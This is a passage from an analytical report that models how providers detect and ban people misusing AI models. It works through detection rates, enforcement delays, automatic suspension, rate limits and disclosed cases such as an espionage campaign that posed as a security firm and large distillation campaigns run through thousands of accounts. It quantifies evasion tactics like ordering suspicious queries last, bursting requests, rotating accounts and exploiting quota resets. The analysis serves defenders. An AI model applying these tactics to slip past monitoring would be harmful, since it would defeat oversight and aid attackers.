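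The formula also assumes that detection happens at a steady rate, however many questions the attacker asks. This fits cases where detection comes from a tip by the police or another company. The attacker can then improve his chances by working faster. At 100 answers a day, his chance of getting all 50 rises from 8.7% to 78%.

A classifier works differently because each query gives it another chance to raise a flag. If each query raises a flag with probability *p*, the attacker's chance of sending *n* queries without a flag is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 50 queries and a flag probability of 5%, that chance is 7.7%, whether the attacker takes an hour or a week. The two formulas agree exactly when *m* = *rp*/(1 − *p*), which means that detection speeds up in proportion to the attacker's speed.

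### Adding the enforcement delay

Hurrying helps the attacker against a classifier too once there is a delay between the flag and the ban. He receives *rd* answers during the delay, so he succeeds if his first *n* − *rd* queries raise no flag:

chance of success = (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *rd*) if *rd* < *n*, and 1 otherwise

This formula counts the flagged answer as one of the *rd* answers he gets during the delay. If he gets it in addition to those, the exponent is smaller by one and his chance is slightly higher. With a two-day delay and the numbers from the example, his chance would be 23% instead of 21%.

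The table shows his chance of success when he needs 50 answers and gets ten a day.

| Enforcement delay | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 2 days | 55% | 21% | 4% |
| 4 days | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 5 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the provider takes five days to ban him after the first flag, even a perfect classifier can't stop him, because he gets all 50 answers before the ban. With a shorter delay, the provider can compensate with a better classifier, but the flag probability it needs rises quickly. To keep his chance of success at 1%, the provider needs a flag probability of about 9% if it bans him at once, 14% if it takes two days and 37% if it takes four.

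The first flag comes at query 1/*p* on average, so the attacker can expect to receive about

1/*p* + *rd*

answers before he loses access, if he keeps asking. With a flag probability of 5% and a delay of two days, that is about 40 answers. A provider might take comfort from an average below 50, but more than a fifth of such attackers still get all 50, since the first flag often comes much later than average.

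### When some attackers are harder to detect

The formula assumes that a flag is equally likely on every query and that one miss tells us nothing about the next, which is not true of someone with a universal jailbreak. A provider can see how much this matters with a short simulation:

1. Toss a coin for each attacker. Heads means each of his queries has a 9.5% chance of raising a flag, and tails means 0.5%.
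2. For each query, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below his flag probability, record a flag and stop.
3. Add the queries before the flag to the *rd* answers he gets during the delay.
4. Count him as successful if the total is at least *n*.
5. Repeat for 100,000 attackers and divide the number of successes by 100,000.

The average flag probability is still 5%. With a two-day delay, the result should be within about 0.3 percentage points of 46%, the exact answer from applying the formula to each half. If all attackers were alike, the answer would be 21%.

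| Attackers (average *p* = 5%) | Success with no delay | Success with a two-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| All have a flag probability of 5% | 8% | 21% |
| Half have 9.5% and half have 0.5% | 39% | 46% |
| One in twenty raises a flag every time, the rest never | 95% | 95% |

The mixture also changes what the provider should improve. If all attackers are alike, eliminating the two-day delay prevents 64% of the successes. With the half-and-half mixture, it prevents only 14%, because nearly all the successful attackers are those the classifier rarely flags. The provider would do better to find out why the classifier misses them.

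Data on computer break-ins suggest that such mixtures are common. Farhang and Grossklags examined 1,795 publicly disclosed incidents of hacking or malware and found exact discovery times for only 150, which averaged 198 days. If defenders had discovered every intruder at the same constant rate, they would have found about 10% within 20 days and 26% within 60. They actually found 23% and 33%. This excess of early discoveries, along with others that took years, is consistent with some intruders being easier to notice than others. The data include only incidents that someone eventually discovered and made public, and a few of the dates may be wrong.

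Only five of the 1,795 incidents had an exact figure for how long the thief took to get the data out. Four of those also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the thief finished before the theft was discovered. In one case, the thief took two days and the victim noticed after fifteen. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the small number shows how little of the data these models need existed, even in a field that had been collecting it for years.

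### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about the critical detection point can save his most suspicious questions for last. Suppose 20 of his 50 questions each have a 12.5% chance of raising a flag and the other 30 have none, so the average is again 5%. If he gets ten answers a day and is stopped two days after a flag, a flag on any of the last 20 questions comes too late. He therefore always succeeds if he asks the suspicious questions last, but has a 7% chance if he asks them first.

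In their uplift model, Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards slow novices down but do not change which requests they make or in what order. This is a poor assumption for someone who has studied how the provider detects misuse, though it may be reasonable for novices who do not know what they will need next.

Physical security models show how much this kind of planning can help an attacker. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) simulated 100,000 attacks on an imaginary nuclear facility for each of several strategies. Guards interrupted 86% of intruders who chose their route at random and 83% of those who knew the layout, the defences and the critical detection point. When an insider also disabled sensors and barriers on the route, guards interrupted 73% of the best-informed intruders.

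These intruders have to get through the facility's layers of protection before they reach the target, whereas someone misusing an AI model can often change the order of their questions and can also ask them faster or slower. If each answer has a 5% chance of being flagged and the attacker is stopped two days after the first flag, an attacker who needs 50 answers succeeds 13% of the time at five answers a day, 60% at twenty and always at twenty-five, a rate that software can easily exceed.

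His average speed can also be misleading. If he spends four days preparing his questions and asks all 50 on the fifth, he still averages ten a day, but a one-day delay is long enough for him to succeed. So the provider needs to know how many answers an attacker can collect during the delay.

The attacker could also disguise his queries, but he would usually need more of them. Suppose splitting them into harmless-looking parts halves the chance that each query is flagged, from 5% to 2.5%. With a two-day delay, this improves his chance of success only if the project takes fewer than about 81 queries, compared with 50 undisguised. If it takes 100, his chance falls from 21% to 13%.

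The attacker can also send the guarded model only the questions that a weaker model without safeguards can't answer. If the weaker model can handle 30 of his 50 questions, he needs only 20 answers from the guarded one. At ten answers a day, he gets all 20 during a two-day delay.

### Several accounts

If the attacker can open a new account as soon as the provider bans the last one, he gets at least 20 answers from each account during the two-day delay. With one account, he gets his 50 answers 21% of the time. With two in succession, the delays give him 40 answers, so he needs at least ten more in total from before each account is flagged, and he gets them about 90% of the time. With three, he always succeeds, even if the provider flags his first query on every account.

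The attacker can get a similar effect faster by using several accounts at the same time. With five accounts that each give ten answers a day, he gets all 50 in one day, before a two-day delay ends on any of them. If the provider can link the accounts and closes them all after the first flag, the formula for a single account applies again, with *r* as their combined rate. The provider then stops this attacker only if it acts within a day.

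### Uncertain delays and an uncertain *n*

When the delay varies, a provider that puts its average delay into the formula will usually underestimate the attacker's chances. Suppose it bans half of all flagged attackers immediately and half after four days. The average delay is two days, for which the formula gives attackers a 21% chance of success, but they succeed 34% of the time because the slow bans help them more than the immediate ones hurt them. Variation can instead help the provider when the average is already too long, as in the earlier comparison of two providers with the same average.

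Uncertainty about *n* has a similar effect. If *n* is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 80, the average is again 50. With a two-day delay, the attacker succeeds 100%, 21% or 5% of the time, which averages 42%. A provider that used its best guess of 50 would estimate the risk at 21%, half the true figure. Calculating the result for a range of values is safer.

### Estimating how long an attack takes

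Cybersecurity researchers have tried to estimate the attacker's time directly. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, distinguish three situations. If the attacker already has a program that exploits one of the target's known weaknesses, he needs about a day. If not, he tries to find or write one, which takes 5.8 days per attempt. If he can't exploit any of the known weaknesses, he has to wait for a new one or discover it himself. The model multiplies the time for each situation by that situation's probability and adds the results.

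The probability that he has a suitable program ready is

1 − e^(−*vx*/*k*)

where *v* is the number of known weaknesses in the target, *x* the number of programs he has and *k* the number of weaknesses known anywhere, which was 9,447 at the time. The researchers assumed that a novice has 50 such programs and an expert 450. Against a target with 19 weaknesses, this gives the novice a 10% chance and the expert a 60% chance.

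They applied the model to an industrial control system before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade removed 86% of the system's known weaknesses, but its most exposed component still had 11 of its original 19. The table shows estimates of how many days it would take to break into that component.

| Attacker | 19 known weaknesses | 11 known weaknesses | No known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
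| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

If a defender needs 14 days to detect and remove an intruder, the upgrade changes the outcome only for the beginner. Skill matters much more. An AI model that enabled a novice to work like an intermediate attacker would cut the novice's time from 55.5 days to 6.5.

McQueen and colleagues stress that they had not validated these estimates, and they chose some of the inputs more or less arbitrarily. According to the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), one successor to their model takes its inputs from published severity scores for each weakness, though its users still have to guess the attacker's skill. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) represents the time to compromise as a full probability distribution. This suits a race better than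 an average does, because an attacker who takes 20 days on average may sometimes finish within five.

The three situations have rough counterparts in AI misuse: copying a working jailbreak from a forum, adapting one that has stopped working, and finding a new one. A provider could estimate the search time in the same way if it knew how long each takes and how many attackers do each.

### Estimating the race from account records

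A provider can also learn from whether past misusers first collected *n* answers or lost their accounts. Medical statisticians call this a *competing-risks* problem, as when a patient may die of cancer or of something else first. As *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains, the analyst records the time of the first event and which event it was. The analyst can then estimate a separate rate for each event among the people who have experienced neither yet. In the race formula, these rates correspond to the attacker's progress and the provider's detection.

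Suppose a provider reviews 100 accounts that it knows people misused, and takes 50 answers as the point of success.

| Day | What happens | Accounts still in the race |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The provider bans 50 accounts | 50 |
| 5 | 20 users reach 50 answers | 30 |
| 6 | The provider bans 15 accounts | 15 |
| 8 | 9 users reach 50 answers | 6 |

Of the 100 users, 29 succeeded by day 8. Statisticians call this 29% the *cumulative incidence* of success. Six of the other 71 users were still active, so they had not yet failed.

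The Kaplan–Meier method, the most common way to analyse survival times, gives a very different result if the provider treats banned users as having dropped out of the study. Twenty of the 50 remaining users succeeded on day 5, and 9 of the remaining 15 succeeded on day 8. The estimated chance of success is therefore 1 − (30/50) × (6/15), or 76%. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes this kind of figure as the risk if nothing else could happen first. Here it estimates the share of users who would have succeeded without any bans, so a provider that published it as its failure rate would make its safeguards look much worse than they are.

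Bans stopped 47% of the users (76% minus 29%) only if the banned users would have progressed as quickly as the others. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* warns that nobody can test this kind of assumption with the data, because we never see what would have happened to a patient after the first event. The assumption is probably wrong for AI misuse. Someone who asks many questions quickly is closer to finishing and also more likely to raise a flag, so the banned users may have been the fastest ones. In that case, more than 76% would have succeeded without bans.

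Account closing dates also reveal little about how attackers work. Lindqvist (2022), in *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues*, models such races as a series of hidden stages with several possible endings, and notes that different sets of stages can produce the same distribution of end times. A provider could therefore fit the closing dates well with a model that has the wrong *n*. Its query logs are more informative because they show each step, but only for the misusers it has identified.

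### From one attacker to many

The race formula gives one attacker's chance of success. To estimate the number of successes, the provider multiplies it by the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI can increase both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines *volume uplift* as the number of attackers times the attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. In its simulations of cyberattacks, the total number of attacks generally increases.

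If AI doubled both the number of attackers and the attempts each one made, the volume uplift would be four. A provider that lets 21% of attempts succeed would then have to cut that share to about 5% to keep the number of successes the same. If an attacker needs 50 answers and gets ten a day, and the flag probability is 5%, even immediate bans would not be enough, because 8% of attempts would still succeed. The provider would have to raise the flag probability to about 9% if it kept the two-day delay before bans, or to about 6% if it banned attackers immediately.

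## Attackers that run automatically at high volume

The novices in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Software can send that many in a few seconds, so an automated attacker gains far more from every minute the provider takes to respond. The table shows the effect for an attacker who needs 50 answers.

| Rate | Time to uplift | Answers during a 30-minute delay | Answers during a two-day delay |
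|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 5 days | Fewer than one | 20 |
| 1,000 a day | 72 minutes | 21 | 2,000 |
| One a second | 50 seconds | 1,800 | 172,800 |

If an attacker gets ten answers a day, a provider that takes two days to ban a flagged user can still stop him before he has 50. If he gets one a second, the provider has to detect him and close the account within 50 seconds. He would get 840 answers during a 14-minute human review like the one in the earlier queue example.

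### What automation changes

A program that asks a question every ten minutes around the clock gets 144 answers a day, while a person who asks at the same pace for four hours gets 24. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose AI agents kept looking for software vulnerabilities while the operators were away. Automated accounts can also keep running while reviewers are off work. If reviewers leave at 6 p.m. on Friday and return at 9 a.m. on Monday, a flagged account that gets 1,000 answers a day collects about 2,600 over the weekend.

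An attacker can also run many sessions at once. The same group had a lead agent divide the work among other agents, which ran in parallel. If each answer takes ten seconds, one session takes more than eight minutes to produce 50 answers, and ten sessions take 50 seconds. But if 20 of those answers form a chain in which each depends on the one before, the job takes at least 200 seconds, however many sessions the attacker opens.

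Working in parallel helps an attacker most when he repeats the same job on many victims. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, or about one every three hours. He had found one method that worked and adapted it slightly for each target.

Automation also shortens the time between answers. A person has to read an answer, understand it and try it out, whereas an agent runs the suggested command and puts the result straight into its next request. But an agent may need many more requests to make the same progress, because it sends one for each small step, such as opening a file. If it needs 2,000 requests to do what a person could do with 50 answers, it takes 33 minutes at one request a second, so the 50 seconds in the table is an extreme case.

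Sending queries faster doesn't make each one less likely to be flagged. It may even draw attention, because nobody can type several requests a second. But many honest customers also connect their software to the model, so a high rate is only weak evidence of misuse.

### Work that still has to wait

A project takes at least as long as its unavoidable waits, however fast the answers come. An attacker who needs 50 answers and gets one a second still takes five days and 50 seconds if he has to stop five times for a day each.

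Some of these waits depend on people. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The review adds little delay if the operator is at his desk, but if he is asleep, the attack may wait longer than it has run. Victims cause delays too. An embassy employee may take days to open a fraudulent email, and a company may negotiate for weeks before it pays a ransom.

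Laboratory work is slower still. Anthropic found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The project was still at a very early stage. The planned experiments involved genetically engineered viruses and live animals, and getting answers faster would not have shortened the time the animals took to fall ill.

Network speed also limits how fast attackers can steal data. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours, whether a person or an AI agent started the transfer.

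A wait gives the provider extra time only if the attacker needs the model again afterwards. Suppose he collects his 50 answers in five bursts of ten, with a day's laboratory work between bursts. If the provider flags him during any of the first four bursts, it has almost a day to ban him before the next one.

### What one run can complete

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, tested how far an agent gets without human help. The test, *The Last Ones*, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

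The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. This shows how difficult the task is, but not how long a provider would have to stop a model carrying it out. The institute doesn't report how long the model took, and we can't calculate it from the limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, because models read tokens much faster than they write them. At 50 tokens a second, writing would take about 11 hours if the model wrote two million tokens, but less than three if it wrote 500,000 and read the rest. Running scans and other tools would add to either time.

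A success rate of three in ten also matters more when the attacker is automated, because an automated attacker can start several attempts at once. If five independent attempts each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well. The data are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. TokenFeed reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

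Real networks may be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The researchers had also given Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack, so it didn't need time to find a jailbreak or a way in. They conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but they can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

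### Three disclosed attacks

Anthropic has published enough about several real attacks to show that they were highly automated, but not enough to calculate an exposure window for any of the three in the table. The first is the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the other two come from its September 2026 report.

| | Espionage campaign | Credential theft by a ShinyHunters affiliate | Russian malware-rebuilding loop |
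|---|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Often several a second at the peak | Not published | Not published |
| First misuse | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | Not published | Not published |
| End of access | Bans over the next ten days | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| Published duration | Hours for single phases | About 34 hours for one theft | None |

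The espionage group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a handful. It split its attacks into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. Anthropic says this kept the group unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, until its sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so it is unknown how long detection took.

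After detecting the campaign, Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. The enforcement delay for the whole campaign was up to ten days, though Anthropic presumably closed some accounts much sooner. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. An account open for all ten days would have had time for 40 extractions of six hours each. Anthropic doesn't say whether the successful break-ins came before or after it detected the campaign, so we can't tell whether faster bans would have prevented any of them.

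Anthropic first announced that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. Getting 50 answers would take a twentieth of a second at 1,000 requests a second, but 25 seconds at two a second. If the peak consisted of 5,000 requests at two a second, it lasted about 42 minutes, so we can't assume that the group kept up this rate for days. We also don't know the total number of requests or the number of accounts.

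Outsiders have not been able to check much of this. The Express Tribune reports that several analysts criticised Anthropic for not releasing the technical evidence needed to verify its claims independently. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* says researchers disputed that the automation was unprecedented. Anthropic's 2026 report did include technical traces of several attacks, including addresses the attackers used. Other firms can look for these in their own records, but only Anthropic can see how many requests an account made.

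In the second case, the 34 hours covers only one stage of the attack, according to Anthropic's report. After the break-in that exposed about 200 customers of one software supplier, the affiliate responsible took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over forty organisations. These tokens let a program act as a user who has already signed in. AI agents did nearly all of the work in this stage. Press accounts make the 34 hours sound like the length of the whole attack. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, writes that ShinyHunters took about 34 hours to obtain the credentials.

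This averages about one set of tokens a minute, but we can't infer the request rate from this, because a single command can copy thousands of tokens. If the affiliate used Claude for the earlier break-in, as the description suggests, more than 34 hours must have passed between the first harmful answer it received and its ban. In another break-in by the same criminal network, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

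Access can last much longer than it did in the three-hour takeover. The attackers stole an API key from a victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic doesn't say whether it detected the misuse itself or the key's owner noticed, so we can't tell how much of that time passed before detection and how much passed between detection and enforcement.

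The third case is the Russian espionage group that used agents to rebuild its malware whenever an antivirus product recognised it. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes this process as Anthropic does. A figure of 130 days has circulated for how long the process ran, but it is unconfirmed and does not appear in the text of Anthropic's report. Even if it were confirmed, we could not infer the request rate from it, because the agents may have had little to do between detections.

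For this attacker, how quickly it rebuilds its malware may matter more than how many requests it makes. Suppose antivirus companies take 24 hours to recognise each new version, and the group starts on a replacement only then. If a programmer needs three days to make the replacement, the group has an undetected version 25% of the time. If agents need two hours, it has one 92% of the time. Anthropic warns that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can introduce them, but it doesn't publish how long either takes. Attackers' own claims are a poor substitute for those figures. *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds* describes another group whose agents tested malware against security products. The group claimed rising success rates, but investigators at Sophos, a security company, found that the evidence didn't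 support the claims.

### Suspending accounts automatically

If a person has to approve every suspension, the provider can't stop an attacker who finishes in minutes. It can instead let software suspend the account as soon as a classifier flags it. Anthropic already does this in some form. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case on the "auto-disruption" of a North Korean malware campaign.

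The table uses the race formula to show the chance that an attacker gets all 50 answers he needs when each query has a 5% chance of being flagged.

| Time from flag to suspension | 10 a day | 1,000 a day | One a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, by software | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| 30 minutes, by a reviewer on duty | 8% | 22% | 100% |
| 2 days | 21% | 100% | 100% |

Automatic suspension makes almost no difference against the slowest attacker if a reviewer is always on duty, but it is the only response in the table that works against the fastest. The provider could therefore reserve it for flagged accounts that get more than, say, 240 answers a day. An attacker just below that rate would get five answers during a 30-minute review, and his chance of success would be about 10%.

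These figures are for a classifier that checks each exchange immediately. If software reviews the logs once an hour, an attacker who gets one answer a second can collect up to 3,600 answers before the first flag, and suspending the account ten seconds after that flag achieves little.

The main drawback is that the software also suspends honest users. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless queries, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one flag is enough to suspend an account. Someone who sends 20 queries a day would lose access about once every 100 days, and a company whose software sends 10,000 a day would lose it about every five hours.

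The provider can reduce such errors by waiting for several flags, as in the sequential test described earlier. The test takes the same number of queries at any speed, so it reaches a decision on a fast attacker within seconds. With the earlier flag rates, it identifies 72% of misusers by the 40th query. If they get one answer a second and the provider takes ten seconds to cut them off, they lose access before their 50th answer, but the other 28% still succeed.

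Even a very accurate rule can suspend more honest users than attackers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about two a day. If a provider with ten million accounts banned attackers at that rate and wrongly suspended one in a million accounts each day, it would suspend ten honest users a day, or four to five for every attacker.

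The cost of a wrongful suspension depends on who loses access. Suppose that suspending an attacker for four hours prevents £100,000 of expected damage. If the same suspension would cost an honest hobbyist £5, the provider should suspend a hobbyist's account whenever the chance of misuse is above 0.005%. If it would cost an honest company £2,000 because its customer service stops working, the threshold is about 2%. Some of the most harmful errors would affect security teams, whose work can look like an attack. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the espionage campaign, and a company responding to a break-in might need a model just as urgently.

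Stolen keys make the choice harder, because suspending the owner's whole account would stop the thief but also disrupt the owner's business. The provider can limit the disruption by cancelling only the stolen key. But the activist who attacked European political parties had software that switched between many stolen keys, so losing one would hardly have slowed him down.

Attackers could also exploit automatic suspension. If a company runs a public chatbot on its own API key, anyone can get the company flagged by typing harmful requests into the chatbot. If the provider responds by suspending the key, a stranger can shut down the chatbot. The provider would do better to block only the individual conversation, as long as the company's software sends it a way to identify which messages belong together.

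If the suspension lasts only until a person reviews it, a slow review no longer gives attackers more time, but it keeps honest users locked out. Most people could tolerate an occasional 30-minute lockout, but if reviews take a day, an honest company could lose a day's business.

When Anthropic's systems detect signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, they can require the user to verify their identity rather than ban the account immediately. Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Verification takes an honest user a few minutes, but a criminal may be able to automate this step too. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked the AI companies also ran bots that opened accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, got past the identity checks there and saved the accounts for later.

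An attacker with a similar stock of AI accounts could switch to the next one as soon as he lost the last. At one answer a second, with the 5% flag probability and a ten-second delay, he would get about 30 answers from each account on average. Two accounts would usually be enough to get all 50 answers, which would take about a minute.

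## Rate limits and query budgets

A provider can slow an automated attacker by capping how many queries each account may make in a given period. This cap, called a *query budget*, puts a ceiling on *r*, the number of answers the attacker gets per day, so it limits the damage even when the classifier doesn't detect the harmful questions.

### How a limit works

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a *token bucket*, where a token is a permit to send a request, not a piece of text. Each request uses one permit, and new permits arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket holds 60 permits and gains one a second, a customer who has been idle can send 60 requests at once and then one a second. Over a long period, the refill rate determines *r*. But the bucket's size matters too, because an attacker who needs 50 answers could get them all from a full bucket. Anthropic says it may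 enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, which leaves little room for bursts.

A daily cap is simpler than a rolling window, but an attacker can exploit its reset. Google, for example, resets its daily quotas for the Gemini models at midnight Pacific time. If such a cap were ten queries a day, an attacker could send ten just before midnight and ten just after. A rolling window prevents this by counting the queries in the past 24 hours.

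A provider can also cap only queries on risky topics. A classifier scores each query, and only those above a threshold count toward the cap, so a user might get ten virology questions a day and unlimited cooking questions.

Other caps rise as an account gets older or its owner verifies their identity. Google moves a customer to its second paid tier only after the customer has spent $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to its third after $1,000 and 30 days. This makes a ban more effective, because a banned user has to start again with the lowest cap. The man in the opening example needed fifteen more answers when he lost his first account. If new accounts got two answers a day instead of five, getting those answers would take him more than a week instead of three days. But an attacker can open accounts in advance and let them age, and a stolen API key comes with its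 owner's limits.

### The longest delay a budget can tolerate

Let *C* be the daily cap on each account and *a* the number of accounts the attacker controls. He can get at most *a* × *C* answers a day, so he gets up to *a* × *C* × *d* during the enforcement delay. If that is at least *n*, he succeeds even if the provider flags his very first query. The delay therefore has to be shorter than

longest tolerable delay = *n* / (*C* × *a*)

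Suppose someone misusing a model needs 50 answers, and each account is capped at ten a day. With one account, the provider has five days to stop him. With twenty accounts, he can get 200 answers a day, so the provider has six hours.

Both results assume that permits arrive steadily. If the quota resets at midnight, a user with one account can use five daily quotas in little more than three days, so the provider has about three days to stop him instead of five. With twenty accounts, he can ask two or three questions on each and finish in minutes without reaching the cap on any.

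The formula gives the delay at which the provider has no chance of stopping the attacker, and a slightly shorter delay is hardly better. If the attacker needs 50 queries and each has a 5% chance of being flagged, the provider can hold his chance of success to 10% only if a flag on any of the first 45 or so would stop him before he finishes. The delay between a flag and the shutdown can therefore be no longer than he takes to get about five answers. At ten queries a day per account, that is twelve hours with one account and 36 minutes with twenty, even if the provider links all twenty and closes them together.

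With one account and a two-day delay before a ban, lowering the cap from ten queries a day to two cuts the attacker's chance of success from 21% to 9%. No cap can reduce it below the 8% he would have if bans were immediate. But at two queries a day he needs 25 days, which leaves more time for a tip from the police or another company.

### Why providers don't set low caps

A flat cap, which counts every query equally, works badly when *n*, the number of answers an attacker needs, is small. A provider would have to limit each account to less than one query every two days to make an attacker with twenty accounts spend more than five days collecting 50 answers. A scientist who needs five answers to get past one obstacle could collect them on the first day under almost any cap that honest users would accept.

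The major providers' limits for business customers are far higher. The table shows the limits they published between July and November 2026. OpenAI's figures come from its *Rate limits*.

| Provider | Limits on the lowest standard paid tier | How limits rise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, and $500 a month | With usage history and account standing |
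| OpenAI | $100 a month, plus limits for each model | With money paid, up to $200,000 a month after $1,000 |
| Google | $10 in any ten minutes for some customers, plus limits for each model | With money paid and time since the first payment |

Anthropic may start new customers on lower, unpublished limits, partly to prevent fraud. On the lowest standard tier, the tightest limit is often on output tokens per minute, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is 100,000 per customer. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens, an attacker who needs 50 answers can get them in thirty seconds. The $500 monthly limit wouldn't stop him either, since it would buy 25,000 answers if each costs two cents.

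Consumer apps have had much lower caps. Free users of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, could make five requests a day and subscribers could make 100 or 500, according to The Decoder's *Google reveals Gemini AI pricing and usage limits*. Getting 50 answers would have taken ten days on one free account but one day on a subscription.

Business limits are so high largely because of coding agents. According to a tutorial on the developer site SitePoint, rapid work with a coding agent can use up a limit of 50 requests a minute in under ten seconds. An honest programmer whose agent sends 2,000 requests a day uses forty times as many as the attacker needs in total. A cap low enough to hinder the attacker would stop the programmer's work within seconds each morning.

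These limits also share out computing capacity, so they measure load better than danger. Anthropic, for example, doesn't count most text that it has already processed and stored for reuse toward its limits. Both Anthropic and OpenAI apply their limits to a whole organisation, which may have thousands of users. OpenAI therefore advises its business customers to cap each user's usage and either cut off or manually review anyone who goes over. A company whose chatbot users normally send twenty messages a day can set a much lower cap than OpenAI can without blocking normal use.

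Customers who don't need immediate answers can submit requests in bulk. Anthropic's lowest standard tier accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch. An attacker could get many answers this way, but since batch customers expect to wait, the provider could run a slower, more accurate classifier before releasing any of them.

### Counting only risky queries

A provider should block clearly dangerous questions rather than limit how often a user can ask them. A cap is more useful for borderline questions, which a weapon builder and an honest biologist might both ask.

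If only a share *u* of the attacker's queries counts towards the cap, *n* in the budget formula becomes *u* × *n*, because the rest are unlimited. The table shows how long the attacker needs to get 50 answers if permits arrive steadily.

| Cap on each account | One account | Twenty accounts | Honest users most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day, all queries | 72 minutes | 4 minutes | Heavy users of coding agents |
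| 10 a day, all queries | 5 days | 6 hours | Almost everyone who uses the model regularly |
| 2 a day, risky queries only, 90% of his counted | 22.5 days | 27 hours | Specialists in risky fields |
| 2 a day, risky queries only, 20% of his counted | 5 days | 6 hours | Specialists in risky fields |

In the last row, the attacker has split or disguised his questions so well that the classifier counts only one in five. The cap still slows him as much as a flat cap of ten queries a day would, and most honest users never notice it. If the classifier counts 0.05% of harmless queries, the programmer whose agent sends 2,000 a day averages one counted query a day and has more than two on about 8% of days. On those days, he loses only the counted queries beyond the cap.

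A virologist is much worse off, because she might reach the query cap with her third question of the morning. The provider can raise it for her after checking where she works.

A cap on risky queries does nothing against a universal jailbreak that also fools the classifier, since *u* is then zero. A flat cap still applies, so a provider has reason to combine a high cap on all queries with a low cap on risky ones.

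### Copying a model through many accounts

A flat cap should work best against model copying, or distillation, because it takes a great many answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

We can't tell from the average of 670 exchanges per account whether a daily cap would have helped, because Anthropic didn't say how long the accounts were active. Over 90 days, 670 exchanges is about seven a day, but over one week it is 96 a day. The average also combines three very different campaigns. Moonshot's had over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, each account handled at least 3,400 on average, about five times the overall figure.

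The later campaign attributed to Alibaba involved more than 151 million exchanges. Anthropic reported that at the campaign's peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. The whole campaign used more accounts than that, since one of its two main pools alone had nearly 5,000. Dividing the total exchanges by 3,500 therefore gives an average that is too high, about 43,000 per account.

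Daily averages are more useful for judging a cap. The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic. The last row describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, and its figures come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

| Campaign attributed to | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
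|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
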